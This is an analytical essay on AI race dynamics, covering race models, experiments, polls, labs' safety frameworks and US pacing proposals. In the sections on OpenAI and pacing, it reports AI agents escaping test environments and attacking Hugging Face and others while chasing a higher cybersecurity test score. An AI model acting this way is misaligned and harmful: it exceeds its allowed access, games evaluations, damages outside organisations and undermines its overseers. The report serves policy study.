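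The harm from losing doesn't change this threshold, but it does change how much one side must trust the other in order to hold back. If the chance of disaster is 20%, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side will build is below 56%. If losing would be as bad as a disaster, that limit drops to 20%. Language that makes a rival's victory sound catastrophic can therefore lead a side that would have held back to race instead, even if everyone agrees about the technical risk.

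Grace's argument goes further than a stag hunt, because she doubts that racing is wise even against a rival that races. The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a second project adds no danger. If each project brought its own 20% risk, two projects would bring a 36% risk. Holding back against a racing rival would then be better than racing, at about −2.6 compared with −3.2. But if losing the race were as bad as a disaster, racing would again be better, at −5.8 compared with −9. Grace's conclusion therefore depends on losing the race being much less bad than losing control of AI.

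A competitor may also misjudge how careful it is. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace described people crossing thin ice who could all arrive safely if they stepped carefully. One of them decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint too, and less carefully. American developers who think they must win because they are more responsible than Chinese ones are making the same argument. They may be right about who is more careful, but rushing can still lead to disaster.

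*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Someone who treats the rival's speed as fixed will therefore overestimate the benefit of going faster. The paper assumes that speed reduces safety, which Aschenbrenner would accept for the last stage of development but not for the whole race.

Showing competitors that racing is bad for them would not be enough to stop them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is 0.1 ahead with enmity at 0.5 wins with a safety level of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It would have done better to insist on complete safety and let the rival win at a safety level of almost 0.9, for an expected payoff of 0.45. But once the rival has chosen that level, the leader can win by giving up only a little safety. The rival responds by giving up a little more. Each step makes sense at the time, so they continue down to 0.2.

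Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies can fall into a similar trap. If the market is large enough, companies race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Executives could therefore sincerely fear AGI and still build it without being inconsistent, and a binding commitment would help them more than another argument about the danger.

### People in an invented race

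In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 online participants into pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever got further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split it.

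A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. Two players who always chose Unsafe in the riskiest version would tie, and each would have a 90% chance of losing their earnings. Participants still chose Unsafe often.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people who liked risk in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, and that prediction failed too.

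Looking for other patterns, they found that participants tended to copy their opponent. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants also seemed more likely to play Unsafe when they were behind, but the evidence for this was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step ahead reduced the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter after both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant. In another version, it was not significant.

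The researchers noticed these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so someone should test them again on new participants. All the participants had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made them less safe. A better test would have some people develop the same technology alone. The setback in this game also hurt only the player who caused it, while the disasters in most race models hurt everyone.

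An executive risks far more than a participant's fee and can consult engineers, lawyers and a board, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about imitation than as a prediction of how executives would behave. If executives also respond mainly to what their competitors just did, one visible shortcut could spread through an industry even if nobody in it particularly likes risk.

Role-playing games give players more freedom to bargain and bluff. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) discusses Intelligence Rising, a game in which facilitators guide players through possible futures for AI. Clients paid for roughly half of the games it covers. Such games can reveal how a plan might fail in ways its designers overlooked, especially if the players include people who make similar decisions at work.

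But the designers of any such game decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is to hurry, so a catastrophic ending may reflect the game's rules more than the world. The charity that now owns Intelligence Rising also aims to raise awareness of AI risks. That is a good reason to try its games with different rules before treating a common ending as a forecast, though it does not make the games misleading. Players can also take risks more freely than a real minister can, because the country they run is imaginary.

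### Messages about China

Survey experiments come closer to testing the effect of competitive language. In its 2019 survey, GovAI randomly assigned some Americans to read one of three short articles. One said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

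Only the Musk article had a clear effect, and it produced the 27% fall in support for investing more in military AI. The article that urged Americans to stay ahead of China had little effect on their views. But everyone in the survey, including those who read no article, was first told that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared different messages about a race, and cannot show whether hearing about a race at all changes people's views.

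It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both articles described the same danger. Musk may have been more persuasive, or the appeal to common humanity may have weakened the warning. With three messages and two policy questions, one result could also be partly due to chance.

The same survey suggests that many Americans misjudged the lead. GovAI asked each respondent to rate one country's AI research. Of those asked about America, 46% rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about China. In the Armstrong model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks. But officials have intelligence briefings, and executives test their competitors' models, so they may not make the same mistake as the public.

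### What the public would trade for the lead

Polls show that Americans want their country to lead in AI and want AI companies to be careful. Gallup found that 79% think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. It also found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents want to keep rules for AI safety and data security. People can easily support both goals when they are not asked to choose between them.

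Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between speed and caution in developing AI. In May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). That question did not mention China. In December, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and about 80% chose the careful approach (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

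Mentioning China does not seem to have made people much keener on speed. But the two polls surveyed different groups in different months, and the Fox question mentioned that care would help "manage potential risks to the U.S.", so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Pollsters could test this directly by splitting a sample at random and asking one half about slower progress and the other half about slower progress that helps China.

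Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if that might mean losing America's lead. A possible loss is easier to accept than a definite one, and voters might answer differently if a Chinese company released the world's best model.

Many voters are also unsure where the competition stands. In June 2026, 33% of Americans were not sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Gallup found that 22% thought their country was falling behind others and 12% thought it was moving ahead. Opinions based on so little knowledge may shift quickly when politicians and news programmes repeat a single message.

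Americans' behavior can also differ from what they tell pollsters. RAND, whose survey found strong support for American leadership, notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's app stores after its release in January 2025. A person can want America to win and still use a free Chinese chatbot, just as an executive can sincerely support safety and still release a model early.

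The polls make it hard for officials to claim that voters are demanding speed at the expense of safety. But a voter who prefers strict rules may care much more about prices or immigration at the next election, so a president may be able to ignore that preference without losing votes. Company executives answer to investors and customers instead of voters, and these polls did not measure the views of either group.

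## Have AI companies changed safety decisions because of competition?

AI companies have loosened written safety commitments because of competition, and Anthropic has given competition as a reason. Its effect on decisions about particular models is harder to show, since employees usually see a deadline but not the reason for it. Most of the documented pressure came from other American companies. Executives mention China mainly when they explain why they will not stop developing AI altogether.

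### What the frameworks allow

Frontier safety frameworks are largely voluntary, so developers can rewrite their own. In its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

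Other developers have also made their precautions conditional, though xAI's condition concerns a model's benefits rather than its rivals.

| Developer | Version | What could loosen its precautions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | A close competitor lacks strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic no longer promises to delay |
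| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols |
| Meta | February 2025 | The model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, for example because other tools already make it possible |
| xAI | August 2025 | The company expects a risky model to do more good than harm, for example by helping defenders more than hackers |

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for some dangers. Suppose a rival's unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1% to 3%. A second unguarded model might raise it only to 3.2%, because anyone who wants help can already get it. The second company can say that its release adds 0.2 percentage points, although the same model would have added 2 if it had come first.

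But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. If five developers each block 95% of dangerous requests and one then drops to 60%, the other four could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the worst. OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has kept the promise.

The reasoning is also much weaker for accidents. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little danger. But if a developer loses control of its own model, a rival's carelessness does not reduce the damage. A framework that relaxes safeguards against misuse and accidents for the same reason is therefore too permissive about accidents.

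OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate document. A company that loosens its voluntary framework does not necessarily change its legal duties.

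### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures.

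The promise allowed exceptions from the start. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its clause about competitors six months later.

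On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also included new requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and have outside experts review some of these reports. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, would both have to approve if the company justified going ahead largely by saying that other companies' models already posed similar risks.

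An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay, both involving a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors are close but can all make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

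Anthropic makes no such promise when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is what people usually worry about in a race. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it hasn't promised. Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions since February, the latest in July.

The appendix is unusually good evidence that competition matters, because we rarely know what a company would do without rivals. Anthropic has written that it would delay if it had a clear lead, and would stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

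### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

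The second reason was that Washington had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place on its own. RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

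Other statements emphasize rivals more. Semafor quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

These statements deserve more weight than most stated reasons, because a company that markets itself as cautious has little to gain by admitting that its competitors made it less willing to pause. The other two reasons also explain less of the change. A company could respond to ambiguous tests by rewriting its thresholds, and to impossible safeguards by choosing different safeguards, without making its promise to delay depend on what its competitors do.

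In its new policy, Anthropic worried about a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, but acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen". Competition therefore changed a promise about future models, but is not known to have changed a decision about any particular model.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributed Anthropic's decision to revise the policy to competitive pressures. He thinks this explanation is oversimplified but "doesn't seem wrong". He reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. This loss of trust is harmful because a promise to hold back works best when competitors believe it.

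### The race to the top

In its defence, Anthropic argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and they have a reason to improve because employees and customers prefer a company with a good record. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

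There is some evidence that competition has changed companies' safety decisions. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, which gave other developers something to copy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

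A race to the top should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice. A recruit can read a company's safety policy but cannot easily tell whether the company cut its tests short. A rival can copy a better filter without losing time, but if another company pauses for three months, the rival may gain more by continuing. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its own appendix. It promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard if it can do so at no greater cost, but not necessarily to delay a model.

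Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. If Anthropic's policy encouraged others to make promises in 2023, its retreat in 2026 could encourage them to make weaker ones. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published language that made some precautions depend on other developers' behaviour. They may have copied one another or each noticed the same problem.

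Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy. A leading company has more influence over its competitors, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the approach and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. To judge whether the strategy has made AI safer overall, one would have to weigh the precautions Anthropic inspired against how much it accelerated the field, and nobody has a good measure of either.

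### The case against Anthropic

In November 2026, many people who worry about AI concluded that the strategy had failed. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement against the company. According to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests.

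*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the number of signatories at more than 1,000. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they include safety researchers as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible. They cannot all want Anthropic to slow down, and some have founded AI companies. They share a distrust of a company that, as the centre's director Dan Hendrycks puts it, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

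The accusation about weaker pledges is largely correct, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February decision, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation of why the old one had failed. The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. The company sought changes to California's SB 1047 before giving it qualified support, but it later endorsed SB 53.

The accusation about racing is the hardest to answer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic also presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic can build such systems safely, but a company raising money has a strong incentive to keep believing that it can.

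Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the offering. The change of policy came nine months earlier, so public shareholders could not have caused it. Private investors or preparations for the sale might have influenced it, but there is no public evidence that they did. Shareholders could have more influence from now on, because executives now see quickly in the share price how investors react to a delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion.

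Caution can also bring political trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic was telling investors that its public stance on safety might cost them money. But companies list many possible dangers in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that political pressure changed a decision.

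### Less time to test

Google is the clearest early case of competition changing a company's attitude to risk. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had built capable chatbots but kept them from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation. In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster route through its ethics reviews. The timing makes OpenAI the obvious cause. The risks Google had in mind then, such as false or offensive answers, were much less serious than losing control of a powerful model.

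OpenAI later faced similar pressure. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI released the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

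In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some of the newspaper's eight sources linked the change to pressure to release models quickly, and the article named Meta, Google and xAI as competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

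Both explanations could be true. A computer can run tests in an hour that would take people weeks, so shorter testing is not necessarily worse. But automation helps least with unfamiliar dangers, because somebody first has to think of the right question. One tester of GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A company that allows a week would probably miss a similar danger, whether it shortened testing to compete with Google or because its testing software had improved.

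To show that competition caused the shorter tests, we would want to compare OpenAI's releases under more and less competitive pressure. There is too little public information to do this. Companies choose their own release dates, rarely publish how many days each test took, and may test intermediate versions of a model long before the final one is ready.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a September 2026 *New York Times* article, reports that two employees emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

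Months later, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. The measures the employees wanted might not have stopped them. 杨 (2026) notes in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases of models escaping from tests and attacking outside computers. OpenAI had the most incidents of concern, but its handling of two emails cannot explain the incidents at the other companies.

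OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously and had channels for raising concerns. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster as its models became more capable.

The emails are better evidence of haste than of its cause. Executives might want to release a model on time because of a competitor, a promise to customers or the need to raise money. The *Times* also quoted Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory more intent on beating competitors than on protecting its systems. But Saxe is an outsider who was judging the company's behaviour, not reporting what its executives had told him.

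A separate Reuters investigation, republished by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's security. They said employees had repeatedly told the company's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information about its technology. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

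These complaints help separate commercial rivalry from national rivalry. A company worried mainly about China overtaking the United States should be especially careful to protect its secrets, because a successful theft could erase the American lead. It has more reason to put off security work if its main worry is that Google will release a better model next month. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders would rather move fast than be secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries".

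OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and calls protecting its technology "a matter of national importance". It has restricted access to sensitive work, and in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. This large commitment came after years of complaints, when OpenAI's models were already under scrutiny. If OpenAI had been setting its priorities based on rivalry with China, we would expect it to have moved the engineers much earlier.

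### Releases held back

Companies sometimes delay models despite competition. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said the company could not take the weights back once they were public. The Chinese company Moonshot released a competing open-weight model, Kimi K2, at almost the same time, but OpenAI still waited until August. The delay was short, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also used the time to improve the model.

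After the escapes of 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced model and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Chinese accounts of the *Times* report differ on whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or only suspended it. Either way, the company gave up time in a close contest with Google and Anthropic, but it did so after a public failure, when going ahead would have carried legal and political risks as well as technical ones. The episode shows that a company will sometimes slow down despite competition, but it is weak evidence that one will stop before something goes wrong.

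On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause came eleven days after Anthropic went public, when it had good reason to show investors rapid growth. It also came nine months after the company dropped its general promise to pause, which supports Anthropic's claim that the new policy left it free to be careful.

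But Anthropic had the most capable model available to the public, so it could wait more easily than a company trying to catch up. A developer can also keep training new models and using them in its own research while it pauses general release. The decision will be stronger evidence if Anthropic keeps to it after OpenAI or Google releases a more capable model.

### Where China comes in

The length of a delay helps show which rival a company fears. If a leading American developer spends six more weeks testing a finished model, it may lose customers to another American company, but Chinese developers are unlikely to overtake it, because most estimates put them at least three months behind. Fear of China therefore doesn't explain well why a company would cut tests to a few days, unless the lost weeks add up over many models. It explains much better why a company would refuse a pause of a year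 or more.

Amodei uses China in this second way. In his November essay, he argues that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants AI companies to slow down, so he does not treat the Chinese threat as a reason for maximum speed.

The clauses about competitors could make Chinese models a direct cause of weaker safeguards. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that can help people make a biological weapon once they remove its safeguards, OpenAI could decide that a high-risk system is available "without comparable safeguards" and relax its own. Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, when it called the jailbreak of Fable 5 minor partly because Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It still strengthened its safeguards.

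Competition with China has probably affected companies' safety decisions more through US government policy than directly. Anthropic attributed its change of policy partly to the government's shift toward valuing competitiveness over safety rules. Without such rules, an American company that waits has no assurance that its American rivals will wait too. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. By discouraging regulation, fear of losing to China can therefore make Anthropic less careful even if Anthropic is responding to OpenAI. It is uncertain how much that fear has held back regulation, because lobbying and ordinary dislike of regulation also help explain why Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

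A federal law that set the same minimum testing time for every American developer would help separate the effects of competition among American companies from those of competition with China. Companies could no longer gain on one another by testing for less time than the minimum, but they would still face Chinese competitors. If they then accepted the delay, they had probably been worried mainly about one another. If they kept asking for exemptions as Chinese models came closer to theirs, it would be easier to believe that they were worried about China.

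## Could the United States slow AI development without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow frontier AI research moderately and stay ahead of China, because American developers have far more compute. Stopping altogether would be riskier, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. The question became practical in 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted to go slower.

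### From a letter to an accord

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who had long favoured speed, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

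A week later, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Senior executives were among the first signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

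The letter was easy for companies to support because the employees wanted the tools to be ready but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes OpenAI as saying in its endorsement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Pachocki soon wanted more. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him hoping for voluntary slowdowns, because no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

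Dario Amodei had previously dismissed the idea of a substantial slowdown because he saw no way to make authoritarian countries stop. He changed his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

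Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic would do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

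Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed in public by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman promising to give evaluators the same access. Hassabis was more cautious than Altman or Musk, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026).

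These executives risked little by agreeing in public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the former Treasury official Connor Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. The companies also answer to investors, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay.

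Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed back, stressing the need to stay ahead of China. But on 29 September the White House issued a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps like his embedded evaluators across the industry. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises, but they cannot make it slow down. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that does slow down still has to trust its rivals to slow down too.

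On 30 November, Amodei proposed turning his ideas into law. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Axios, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself.

Some of Amodei's requests do not fit that charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. But a limit on how fast everyone can improve favours whoever is ahead when it begins, and Anthropic was ahead in November.

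### What pacing would restrict

Amodei's version of pacing would let companies keep training new models as long as they took enough time to make them safe. The AI Futures Project described stricter options in *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' letter.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | Using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, for 14 days after training | Safety research, and capability research with older models |
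| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much stronger model to help build the next one, for 60 to 90 days | The same |
| Age limit | Using any model less than about nine months old for AI research | Selling new models to the public |
| Compute floors | Capability research, which would get about 5% of a company's compute | Serving customers (70%) and published safety research (25%) |
| Risk cap | Work that raises a company's estimated risk above a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Anything outside assessors consider safe enough |
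| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | Serving customers |

Waiting to use a new model delays research more when that model would have sped it up more. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to develop with the newest model's help, and the newest model makes research twice as fast as the old one does. During a 75-day wait, researchers using the old model do 37.5 days' worth of work, so the next model arrives 37.5 days late. A 14-day wait delays it by a week. If the newest model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be nine-tenths of the wait. The rule therefore delays research only a little while people do most of the work, and much more once AI does.

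Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the restrictions to cost the company much.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the level he fears, so the waits would total 84 days.

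Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, but would delay progress by less. His proposed law might therefore just reach the lower end of his target, while Anthropic's voluntary wait would fall far short.

### Forethought's calculation

Parrack, of Forethought, assumes that pacing AI development would make it safer and asks whether the United States could do so and keep its lead. He thinks it could, because he sees the country's real advantage as a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research.

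Assuming the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, he estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of its compute advantage.

The American company could use that advantage to proceed more cautiously. Suppose a Chinese developer uses half its compute for research. An American developer with 3.5 times as much compute could match that with about 14% of its own (0.5 ÷ 3.5). If it had also been using half, it could give up 71% of its research compute and still keep pace. Parrack suggests that it might instead use twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival, so that its lead would keep growing, and put the rest into safety and security.

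The 14% figure does not depend on the square root. If research gained less from extra compute, the American company's advantage at full speed would be smaller than 1.9, but equal compute would still give equal speed. The figure does depend on both companies using their chips equally well, and Chinese developers have had strong reasons to become efficient. Epoch AI points out that a new technique narrows the relative gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot.

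On these numbers, the AI Futures Project's compute floors would be slightly too strict for US developers to keep pace. The floors leave 5% of compute for capability research, or effectively 10% if some safety research also makes models more capable. A Chinese developer spending half its compute on research would then slowly catch up.

Parrack also argues that compute matters after the research is done, because it determines how many AI workers a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China then has half a unit left for everything else, while the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. That figure assumes that the United States matches China's research compute only once. If four American companies each used half a unit, the country would have seven units left, or 14 times as much as China.

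The next table shows what would happen to a six-month American lead under two assumptions about China's speed. It gives the lead in months of American research at full speed and leaves out any acceleration from recursive self-improvement.

| American research speed | If American developers can work 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones | If Chinese developers can work just as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Lead grows by nearly six months a year | Lead stays the same |
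| Half speed | Lead shrinks by about ten days a year | Lead is gone in a year |
| Stopped | Lead is gone in about 11 months | Lead is gone in six months |

With a three-month lead, China would catch up in half the time. Parrack's case for pacing therefore depends heavily on the 1.9 figure, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing gap in cyber skills. If Chinese developers kept up by learning from American models, they would gain less and less from them once those models stopped improving.

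### Time lost to accidents

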